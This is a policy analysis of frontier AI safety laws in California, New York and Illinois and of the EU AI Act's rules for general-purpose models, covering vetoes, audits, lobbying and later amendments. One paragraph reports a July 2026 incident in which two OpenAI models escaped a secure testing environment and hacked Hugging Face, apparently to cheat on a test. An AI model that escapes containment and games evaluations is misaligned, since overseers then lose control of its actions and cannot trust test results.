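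In early September, before the Assembly vote, Dean Ball told Transformer that he was roughly 75% confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of the month. Ball had criticised SB 1047 and had recently left a job as a White House adviser on AI. For his forecast to come true, the Assembly had to pass the bill and Newsom had to sign it before October, although Newsom's deadline was in mid-October. Suppose Ball gave the bill a 95% chance of passing the Assembly and thought that a signature, if it came, had a 90% chance of coming by the end of September. His forecast would then imply about an 88% chance that Newsom would eventually sign a bill that reached him (0.75 ÷ 0.95 ÷ 0.9). A well-informed critic of SB 1047 therefore already expected Newsom to sign SB 53 before Anthropic had endorsed it.

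### Why did Newsom sign this one?

The most convincing explanation is that Wiener removed the heavy duties that Newsom had really disliked, especially liability for harm. Wiener told an earlier hearing that SB 53 was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill", according to CalMatters. The thresholds that Newsom had criticised in his veto message are unlikely to have been the main obstacle, because he signed SB 53 even though trade groups had told legislators that its test of company size would miss small but dangerous models.

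This fits sequential veto bargaining, but nobody has shown that Newsom insisted on every concession. He might have signed the July version, in which case the sponsors did not need to give up audits. Notes from the August negotiations could settle this.

The working group's report accounts for the bill's general design better than for the final cuts. The safety frameworks, the mix of mandatory and voluntary incident reporting and the broader grounds for whistleblowing all follow its advice. But the group had called outside assessment essential, and the final bill does not require audits. The group had also cautioned against size thresholds, and the amendments raised the one in SB 53. This suggests that the report's authority did not decide what stayed in the bill.

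The report was still politically useful to Newsom. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he called it a roadmap and said that SB 53 built on it, so he could sign a frontier law without admitting that the veto had been a mistake. The group's three leaders also gave a supportive statement in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), although they said only that the law moves "towards" their principles. Having Li's name on the statement probably helped, because she had opposed SB 1047.

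Changes in the technology explain the signing less well. Models had become more capable, and the experts Newsom had chosen told him so. But he did not mention any particular new capability in his signing message, and if he had become much more worried, he would have had little reason to want a weaker bill than the one he had vetoed. The new evidence may have persuaded him that California needed some law, but it doesn't explain why he accepted SB 53.

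Industry divisions can't explain much either, because the industry was already divided in 2024, when Elon Musk supported SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the last amendments, so its endorsement was partly a response to the concessions. The endorsement did give Newsom a large California AI company to point to when others warned that the law would drive developers away. The quieter opposition probably mattered more, but that too was largely because the bill was weaker.

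Federal AI policy had changed. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, and Newsom cited federal work on safety guidance in his veto message. President Trump then rescinded the order, and his allies in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Newsom released the working group's report under the headline *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (California Governor's Office, 2025). In his signing message, he again pointed to the lack of national AI safety standards.

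Bargaining theory suggests how this could have mattered. On the scale used earlier, a governor whose ideal strictness is 2, and who thinks federal rules already provide 1, will accept a state law up to 3. If the federal rules disappear, the limit rises to 4. So Newsom may have become willing to sign a stricter bill just as legislators sent him a milder one. Both changes would have made him more likely to sign.

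The moratorium is a less likely cause. Before Trump was elected, Newsom had already promised to return to the subject, and Congress had dropped the moratorium by the time he signed SB 53. He may also have wanted to show that he could stand up to Trump and the technology companies before a possible run for president in 2028. That would help explain why he wanted to sign an AI law, but not why the audits had to be removed.

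### A workable first step, or a law without the parts that mattered?

Supporters see SB 53 as a foundation, and MultiState called it a small step that policymakers can build on. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that the law is meant to generate evidence, because nobody yet knows what harms AI will cause. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, notes that the EU lets companies send their safety plans privately to a government agency, while California makes them publish a less detailed version. It also says the law is the first in the world to require reports of dangerous deception by a model.

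The published frameworks could also help people who sue after an accident. Transformer pointed out that courts may use them to decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry. SB 53 creates no new liability, but it leaves liability under ordinary law in place. San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million penalty for 50 deaths comes to $20,000 per life, which is a little misleading because victims could still sue for damages.

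Critics think legislators gave up verification and left the state to trust companies. Without audits, the state depends on employees to reveal that a company has ignored its own framework, and the law does not protect contractors who test models if they speak up. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, objected most to the change on stolen weights. A thief can train the safeguards out of a stolen model, so the state loses its best chance to prevent harm if it hears of the theft only after someone is hurt.

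An incident in July 2026 supports this criticism. Two of OpenAI's models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on a test. The public learned of the incident because OpenAI disclosed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) mentions no deaths or injuries in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, and SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report one of the most serious known failures of control, unless the models had also deceived the company in a way that the law covers.

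A month later OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if they later applied to more companies, but that they might also be necessary. If the new duties applied only to large developers, the current $500 million threshold would exempt most of those competitors.

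Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance plan on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, and was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic already had a similar policy, so the plan probably changed little about how the company worked.

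## Did New York and Illinois restore what California had dropped?

They restored some of it. Illinois will require the independent audits that California's legislators cut from SB 53, and both states set the 72-hour deadline for incident reports that SB 1047 would have imposed. Neither restored the shutdown requirement, new liability for harm or the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. New York's legislature passed such a ban but gave it up in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

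### New York's bill shrank twice

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Bores wrote in a memo that AI developers should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The original bill covered all four, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Large developers would have had to hire outside auditors to verify their compliance and report to the Attorney General every year.

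Legislators removed the audit and the whistleblower protection before they passed the bill in June, so neither was in the version Hochul received. Bores's office believed that New York labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. It is less clear why legislators dropped the audit.

That bill was still much stricter than SB 53. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. It barred developers from releasing a model that they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation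 and $30 million for later ones.

Hochul had until the end of the year to act. In December she crossed out the bill's text and replaced it with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to people who described the document to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused. They negotiated a compromise, and she signed the bill on 19 December. In a memo quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

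The chapter amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced everything the original act had added to New York's business law with a new article. The new article dropped the ban on unsafe releases, the coverage of distilled models and the Attorney General's access to unredacted safety plans. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

New York's legislators won several provisions that California's law lacks. They kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Developers' frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, whereas California requires only a description of their approach. Large developers must also file ownership statements and pay the running costs of a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

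That office's power to write rules may be the most important addition. The amendment, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lets the office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. It could therefore restore, without another vote, some of what legislators gave up. It probably could not order audits, because the act mentions extra reporting and publication but not outside inspection.

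### A partial defeat without a veto

The RAISE Act became law without a veto, and its sponsors called it "nation-leading" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). But the threat of a veto had much of the effect of a real one, because Hochul got a weaker bill before she signed, as Newsom had a year after his veto.

The governor also has more bargaining power under New York's procedure than in the simple bargaining model. In the earlier example, the legislature's ideal was 8, a tough governor's was 2, and a legislature that made a take-it-or-leave-it offer could get 4. If the governor makes the final offer instead, she can propose 2, and legislators will accept because they prefer it to no law.

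Hochul's rewrite was an offer of this kind, and legislators got somewhat more than she first proposed. They had some bargaining power because she needed them to pass the amendment. If they had broken the agreement after she signed the original bill, its stricter text would have remained law. But they had good reason to keep the agreement, since they would need her signature on other bills.

The large developers already had to comply with California's SB 53 from January 2026, so an exact copy in New York would have changed their conduct little. A copy would still have let a second attorney general enforce the rules and offered some protection if California repealed its law. But most of the practical gain for New York's legislators comes from what they added to the California text.

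### How the audit got into the Illinois bill

Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed SB 3312 in Illinois on 3 February 2026. It proposed safety frameworks, incident reports and ILCompute, a public computing resource much like CalCompute. The synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) does not mention an audit.

Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705 went further on child safety. It would have required large AI companies to report safety incidents involving children and to keep a child protection plan for chatbots that minors were likely to use. Edly-Allen also sponsored a Senate version of this bill.

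In April the Senate held two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills, and legislators negotiated privately with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both hired lobbyists in the state capital. The result was SB 315, part of a package of eight bills announced in mid-May. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that Edly-Allen switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the talks. SB 315 included the audit but not the child protection rules.

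This history is hard to trace by bill number. SB 315's number dates from January 2025, according to BillTrack50, because legislators put the new text into an existing Senate bill. SB 3312 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315. A researcher who tracked only numbers would record SB 3312 as a failed AI bill and SB 315 as an unrelated success, although both had the same sponsor and short title.

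The audit was the main point of dispute in committee. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said nothing in the first version would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. TechNet, which had also opposed SB 53, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without established national standards. Jeremy Kudon, who leads the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called audits an expensive requirement for firms with few or no lawyers.

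Kudon's objection is weak as a description of the bill, because the audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His concern about the future is stronger, because a company that adapts someone else's model may have to count the original training towards the computing threshold, and he expected more AI companies to pass $500 million as the industry grows.

*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that amendments answered some of the Republicans' concerns. They specified who could conduct audits, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. They also moved the bill's effective date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that it created no civil liability. The amendments drew on requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

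The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it later that month by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Some parts take effect in January 2027, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the duties to publish a framework and have it audited begin in January 2028.

With margins this large, the sponsors probably could have passed a stricter bill, but the need for Pritzker's signature may have limited them more than the vote count. They also might have lost some of those votes if OpenAI or Anthropic had withdrawn its support.

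### What an Illinois auditor will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, requires the auditor to have relevant expertise and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. Developers must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but they can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking.

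The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy too.

The auditor checks compliance, including whether the company follows its own safety framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is any good. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework, have the auditor confirm it, and still release something risky. He wanted outside evaluators to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

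The Illinois audit is narrower than the one in SB 1047, which also required developers to take reasonable care and banned unreasonably risky releases. But it will start two years earlier than the audit California's legislators cut from SB 53 would have.

Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard requires audits at least as strict. Congress could still override the Illinois law altogether.

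New York's amended RAISE Act does not require a one-time audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it, although Dougherty reported that the state already required one.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported it

OpenAI supported a stricter bill in Illinois after opposing SB 1047 and lobbying against SB 53. Its stated reason was uniformity. It still wanted a federal law, but Congress had not passed one. In an interview with POLITICO, reposted by Encode (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, said he wanted large states to "mirror each other" until their laws amounted to a national standard, a strategy he called reverse federalism.

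A developer normally builds one AI model for the whole country, and a separate version for each state would be expensive. If several large markets have the same rules, developers find it easier to follow them everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center compares this to the EU's privacy law, which many global companies chose to follow worldwide. Illinois legislators estimated that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the US population but 40% of the US AI market.

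The argument is even stronger for publication rules than the market figures suggest, because people in Texas can read an audit report that a company publishes for Illinois. A second state with the same audit rule would add another enforcer and make the requirement harder to abolish, but it would not necessarily produce a second audit.

The bill was also easy for OpenAI and Anthropic to support because it added few obligations. They already had to publish frameworks in California, so the main new requirement was the audit, which would not begin for another year and a half. Auditors would check whether the companies kept their own commitments, and the bill created no new liability. Akerman argues that legislators kept the bill narrow to avoid constitutional and political trouble, and that disclosure and audits are a familiar form of regulation that relies on private expertise.

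Anthropic also supported the more demanding HB 4705, so cost alone cannot explain its position, and its support for SB 315 is not good evidence that it wanted the lightest bill available. The child protection rules might have cost Anthropic less, though, than they would have cost companies whose chatbots are more popular with minors.

Industry was also divided about what uniformity required. Kudon complained that the audit requirement broke the "principle" of three states following the same framework. OpenAI took the opposite view after the bill became law. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed independent audits among the essential elements of a common standard, along with safety frameworks and incident reports. Only Illinois had required audits, so OpenAI's standard was stricter than the laws in California and New York.

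Lehane also warned against "policy creep" and said that federal experts, not states, should manage significant national security risks and conduct highly technical reviews. The outside judgements that Wisor wants could easily fall into that category, so although OpenAI and Secure AI agreed on SB 315, they may well oppose each other on the next bill.

### What copying carried from state to state

Illinois took most of its text from California and several features from New York, including the 72-hour deadline, the higher penalties for repeat violations, and the ownership statements and fees. It did not copy New York's requirement for frameworks "in detail". Each legislature could therefore choose among earlier versions.

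New York and Illinois also copied California's late concessions. Their laws use almost exactly the same narrow definition of a reportable incident as SB 53, so a developer need not report stolen model weights until someone is hurt. The laws probably would not have required OpenAI to report the July 2026 escape of its models either, so a faster reporting deadline would not have helped.

| Provision that California dropped or weakened | New York | Illinois |
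|---|---|---|
| Mandatory independent audit | Removed before the legislature passed the bill | Restored, from 2028 |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Passed, then removed by the amendment | Not restored |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Restored | Restored |
| Reports of stolen weights before anyone is hurt | Not restored | Not restored |
| Duty to be able to shut a model down | Not restored | Not restored |
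| New liability for harm | Not restored | Not restored |
| Maximum penalty above $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

### California regulates auditors but does not require audits

California returned to the subject on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that he referred to "recent incidents" and called for federal rules. It also called the two laws "new audit requirements", which is misleading because neither requires AI developers to be audited.

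Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in early 2025, months before SB 53 gained and then lost an audit requirement, so the bill was not originally an attempt to repair SB 53. An early version would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have had some legal protection if someone sued them for injury or property damage.

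The signed law lets an organisation apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be designated an independent verification organisation. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods for evaluating AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, stress that developers do not have to use these organisations. They mention no legal protection for verified developers in California, but list a similar benefit in Connecticut. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

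Other states are experimenting with verification. Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, set up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems. Verified companies can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April, only commissions a study of whether such organisations would be useful.

These laws could still help the Illinois audit requirement work. Illinois has created demand for auditors, and California will recognise organisations that could supply them. This partly answers TechNet's complaint about missing standards. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that the Illinois agency could also publish guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

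A shortage of independent auditors may be harder to fix. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies and the evaluators those companies already hire. Illinois bars financial interests between the developer and the auditor, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient, even when the current fee does not depend on the result.

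### Does a modest law lead to stronger ones?

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Schweikert that the main question was whether these laws would be a "springboard" to stronger ones or would lock in modest standards. The history of the audit is directly relevant to that question.

| Bill | Audit duty | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Annual, from 2026 | Fell with the veto |
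| RAISE Act, New York (March 2025) | Outside audit and annual reports to the Attorney General | Removed before passage in June |
| SB 53, California (July 2025) | Independent audits, from 2030 | Removed in August |
| SB 315, Illinois (May 2026) | Annual, from 2028 | Became law in July |
| SB 813, California (2026) | None for developers | Became law in September |

Illinois started with California's law, SB 53, and added the audit requirement that California had removed, which supports the view that SB 53 was a springboard. SB 53 probably made this easier because it already required the largest companies to write and publish frameworks, which gave auditors something to check compliance against. Illinois legislators could then debate one new duty instead of a whole system. OpenAI now calls audits essential.

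New York is the best evidence that a modest law can keep other states from passing stricter ones. Hochul used California's SB 53 as the replacement for a stricter bill, and legislators lost the ban on unsafe releases and most of the penalties. Having California's text available made it easy for her to weaken the bill and still sign a frontier law, though without it she might have demanded similar cuts or vetoed the bill. In Illinois, the negotiated bill also displaced one that went further on child safety.

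The audit history supports a limited version of the springboard argument. Legislators have strengthened the checks on whether companies keep their promises, but they have not restored any rule that lets an outsider decide whether those promises are good enough. Two leading developers supported the Illinois law, so its passage does not show that a state can go beyond what those companies will accept. Illinois does not require audits until 2028, so nobody yet knows how demanding they will be.

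The NYU Stern centre wants other states to define what counts as an adequate safety framework. If a state did so over OpenAI's objections, that would be much stronger evidence for the springboard argument than the Illinois law. The common template would look more like an upper limit on state rules if California and New York still had no mandatory audits several years after the Illinois ones began.

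## How did rules for general-purpose models survive the EU AI Act negotiations?

The EU's AI Act nearly lost its binding rules for general-purpose AI models in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed them. Four weeks later, negotiators agreed to include binding rules. The European Parliament had refused to give them up, and the three governments could block a text but not pass their own. Neither side wanted to lose the whole law so close to the 2024 elections. In return for binding rules, Parliament accepted weaker duties than it had voted for in June and left much of the detail to a code of practice.

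### From no rules to strict ones

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, for example, and its makers would have had to meet strict requirements. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the proposal had no rules for it.

This was awkward for European companies that build products on other firms' models. In *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, Zenner gives the example of SAP, a German software company. If SAP had built a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, it would have had to comply with the high-risk rules or risk heavy fines, while OpenAI would not even have had to give SAP the information it needed about the model. Zenner advised Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. His argument gave European businesses a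 reason to want rules for models, although European start-ups that built models later argued against such rules.

The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, started to fill the gap a year before ChatGPT's release. Wang (2025) traces the drafts in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University. In November 2021 Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed regulating a general-purpose model only once someone gave it a purpose that the law covered. France's presidency went much further in June 2022. Its draft would have required the provider of a model that might serve a high-risk use to meet some of the high-risk requirements before selling it, unless the provider's instructions ruled out all such uses.

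Google, Microsoft, several industry associations and the US government objected that a developer cannot foresee what its customers will do with a model. The Czech presidency's text then kept general-purpose models in the law but let the Commission decide 18 months later which requirements they had to meet. The Council adopted this text as its position on 6 December 2022.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's main drafter, later blamed that timing for some of the Act's faults, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* He said ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged apocalyptic scenarios. The pressure was real, but the French draft shows that specialists had already tried to regulate these models before ChatGPT brought public attention to the gap.

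Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023. The position created a category of "foundation models" and would have required their developers to test for and reduce risks, control the quality of training data and write extensive documentation. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose their use of copyrighted material. Open-source models were not exempt.

Companies had lobbied hard against such rules. According to Wang, members of the European Parliament registered 67 meetings on the Act in March 2023, more than in any other month. On 24 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply. A member working on the law replied that Parliament should not let American companies blackmail it, and Altman withdrew the remark two days later.

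### The breakdown of November 2023

The closed trilogue talks began that June and by October seemed to be heading for a compromise. Spain, which now held the presidency, proposed stricter duties for the most capable models only. Most of the large US companies had stopped opposing all rules for models and were arguing about which models the law should cover. On 13 October, Microsoft recommended that negotiators use computing power to decide.

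On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy rejected any binding rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* describes this as an unexpected setback after months of progress. The next day, Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting because Spain no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Zenner, who was there, recalled in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he left the room thinking the Act had "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

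The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper on 19 November. Developers would publish "model cards" describing their models and follow codes of conduct. There would be no sanctions at first, according to a Euractiv report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*.

### Why the three governments could not simply veto the rules

The Council normally passes laws by qualified majority, which requires the support of 55% of the governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. To block a law, at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population have to withhold their support. France, Germany and Italy represent about 47% of the population, so they needed only one more government. Table.Media reported on 21 November that no qualified majority for binding rules was in sight.

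But the joint paper could not pass either, because Parliament had an equal say and rejected it. A US governor can stop a bill by refusing to sign it, but the three governments could only threaten to block agreement on the whole Act, including the rules for high-risk systems and the bans on some uses of AI, which the Council had supported a year earlier.

Negotiators also had little time. Spain's presidency ended on 31 December 2023, and Europeans would elect a new Parliament in June 2024. Wang points out that Belgium, which held the presidency next, would have had only a few weeks to settle a very complicated law. A failed December meeting could have left the unfinished law to a Parliament with different members and priorities, whereas after a governor's veto, a bill's supporters can return with a new one the following year.

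The negotiators had one advantage over the sponsors of a vetoed bill, because the objectors had written down what they would accept while the text was still open. As a result, the negotiators could revise the text quickly instead of seeing it formally defeated and starting again with a new bill.

### The December deal

The first attempt at a compromise, on 20 November, kept the two tiers but, according to Wang, applied the stricter one only to models above 10^26 operations. In the final three-day trilogue, negotiators lowered that threshold to 10^25 before reaching a provisional agreement on 9 December. This made the threshold ten times stricter in the last weeks of a negotiation that Wang describes as a retreat.

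The lower tier applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must write technical documentation, give other developers the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content, as Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* explains. The requirements are lighter for open-source models.

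The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk". Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not pose such a risk.

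In 2023 this looked like a generous concession because GPT-4 was, in Wang's view, the only model above the threshold. Companies have since trained many more models above it, so the stricter tier has grown without another vote.

It helps to compare what the main participants wanted in autumn 2023 with what they got.

| Participant | Wanted | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Strict duties for all foundation models, including outside assessment | Binding duties in two tiers, with no compulsory outside audit |
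| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct with no initial sanctions | Binding duties and fines, with a code as one way to comply |
| Microsoft | A computing threshold for the strictest duties; no public summary of copyrighted training data | A computing threshold; a public summary of training content |
| Mistral, a French start-up | Rules for applications instead of models; no disclosure of training data | Rules for models; a public summary of training content |

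The negotiations weakened Parliament's version, but the final Act kept binding rules for general-purpose models despite opposition from some governments. It is much stricter on these models than the Commission's original proposal, which had no rules for them.

The deal is a good example of decision coupling, which means assembling enough votes to adopt a proposal already on the agenda. Spain had to do most of this. The high threshold, the lighter rules for open-source models and the code of practice were concessions. The three governments had also complained that regulating foundation models broke the principle of treating all technologies alike, and the negotiators instead presented the rules in the final text as covering general-purpose models and systemic risk.

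A package deal may have helped too. In the same session, negotiators had to settle how far the Act would restrict police use of AI and whether it would exempt military and national security systems. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported strong disagreement over the police rules and said France led the demand for a broad security exemption. Suppose a government values that exemption at 3 and model rules at −2, while Parliament values them at −2 and 3. Each would reject the other's proposal on its own, but both would gain 1 by accepting the two together. No public record shows that France made this trade, but negotiating the issues in one session made it possible.

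In *Explaining Digital Regulation through the Multiple Streams Framework*, Decker argues that researchers cannot explain EU digital laws just by finding European equivalents for American concepts, because so many public and private actors share power at different levels. The AI Act negotiations support his argument. Spain was the closest thing to a single dealmaker, but it held the presidency for only six months, and its mandate depended on governments that were listening to companies at home.

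The remaining votes were mostly a formality, as was normal for a law agreed in trilogue. Wang cites a study which found that Parliament passed 96% of trilogue compromises unchanged between 1999 and 2007. Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46 on 13 March 2024, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May.

### Who got the rules softened?

Wang argues that small European AI companies weakened the rules because they had access that the American giants lacked. The thesis uses process tracing, a method that reconstructs a sequence of events to identify causes. US companies lobbied heavily before June 2023, but Parliament's text became stricter. The text became weaker after June, when Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha became active.

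There is good evidence that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had access to senior policymakers. Mistral was three months old when its representatives met senior Commission officials in July, and its leaders attended a dinner hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. One of its shareholders, Cédric O, was a former French digital minister who had supported stronger regulation in office but now campaigned against it. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with members of the German government between June and November, and its founder attended a cabinet meeting in August.

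Wang also concludes that the start-ups did not simply have better arguments, because both groups said that strict rules would hurt European competitiveness. The start-ups may have been more believable because they were European and competed with the US companies, but Wang acknowledges having only indirect evidence of this. Wang also acknowledges that important documents were unavailable and that the thesis's test of the small companies' influence is thin.

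A minister may have heard an argument at a meeting without being persuaded by it. Wang found few records of US companies lobbying national governments, but such meetings may have gone unrecorded. Wang also names no Italian start-up with comparable access, so the thesis does not explain why Italy joined France and Germany.

The best evidence for Wang's view is probably France's change of position. In June 2022, before Mistral existed, the French presidency proposed strict rules for general-purpose models. Seventeen months later, France led the opposition to such rules. Even this is not conclusive, because the 2022 draft may not have shown what the French government wanted, since the country holding the presidency is supposed to broker a compromise.

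A second explanation is that governments were protecting national champions, regardless of who lobbied them. IAPP reported that France and Germany defended their position by saying companies like Mistral would suffer. Officials were already worried about depending on foreign AI. A Commission briefing for its July meeting with Mistral said 73% of foundation models came from the United States and 15% from China. This explanation is compatible with Wang's, and the two differ mainly on whether the companies persuaded the governments or gave them a convenient example.

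Other writers blame the large US companies. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the companies' efforts during the trilogues. Members of Parliament registered 287 meetings on the Act in 2023, about two thirds of them with industry, and Google and Microsoft were among the most frequent visitors. The number of meetings shows how hard the companies tried, but it is a poor measure of their influence, since companies lobby most when a text threatens them. The Act's threshold based on computing power is better evidence of influence, because Microsoft had asked for one. But Spain was already working on tiers, and Microsoft did not get what it wanted on training data.

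Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) also points to the approaching elections. The elections explain well why everyone settled in December, but not why the text became weaker, because both sides faced the same deadline. The start-ups and the governments' hopes for them best explain the November revolt, and Parliament's refusal to give way and the deadline best explain why the revolt failed.

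### The code of practice and the lost liability law

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of that detail. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models in the stricter tier. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still show that it complies with the Act.

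The code brought back some of the outside assessment that Parliament had lost in 2023, and it did so without a vote in Parliament or the Council. Signatories with the most capable models agree to let independent evaluators test those models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. These exceptions are broad, and the duty is weaker than a legal requirement for an audit.

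OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and so did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had fought binding rules two years earlier. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) had warned in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the Act's success would depend on effective enforcement. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so compliance in the first year depended mostly on their willingness to cooperate.

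The Commission's separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022 to help people sue for harm caused by AI, did much worse. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of its duties had led to the harm. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* cites legal scholars who were still discussing in 2024 whether the directive could encourage companies to make generative AI safer. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

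Unlike with the model rules, opponents could let the directive stall without losing anything else they wanted, and no deadline forced them to settle. People harmed by AI can still sue under national law and the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Commission reopened negotiations on the AI Act in November 2025 by proposing to simplify it. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the main rules for high-risk systems would have started to apply.

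| Part of the AI Act | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Duty from 2 August 2026 | Four extra months for systems already on the market |
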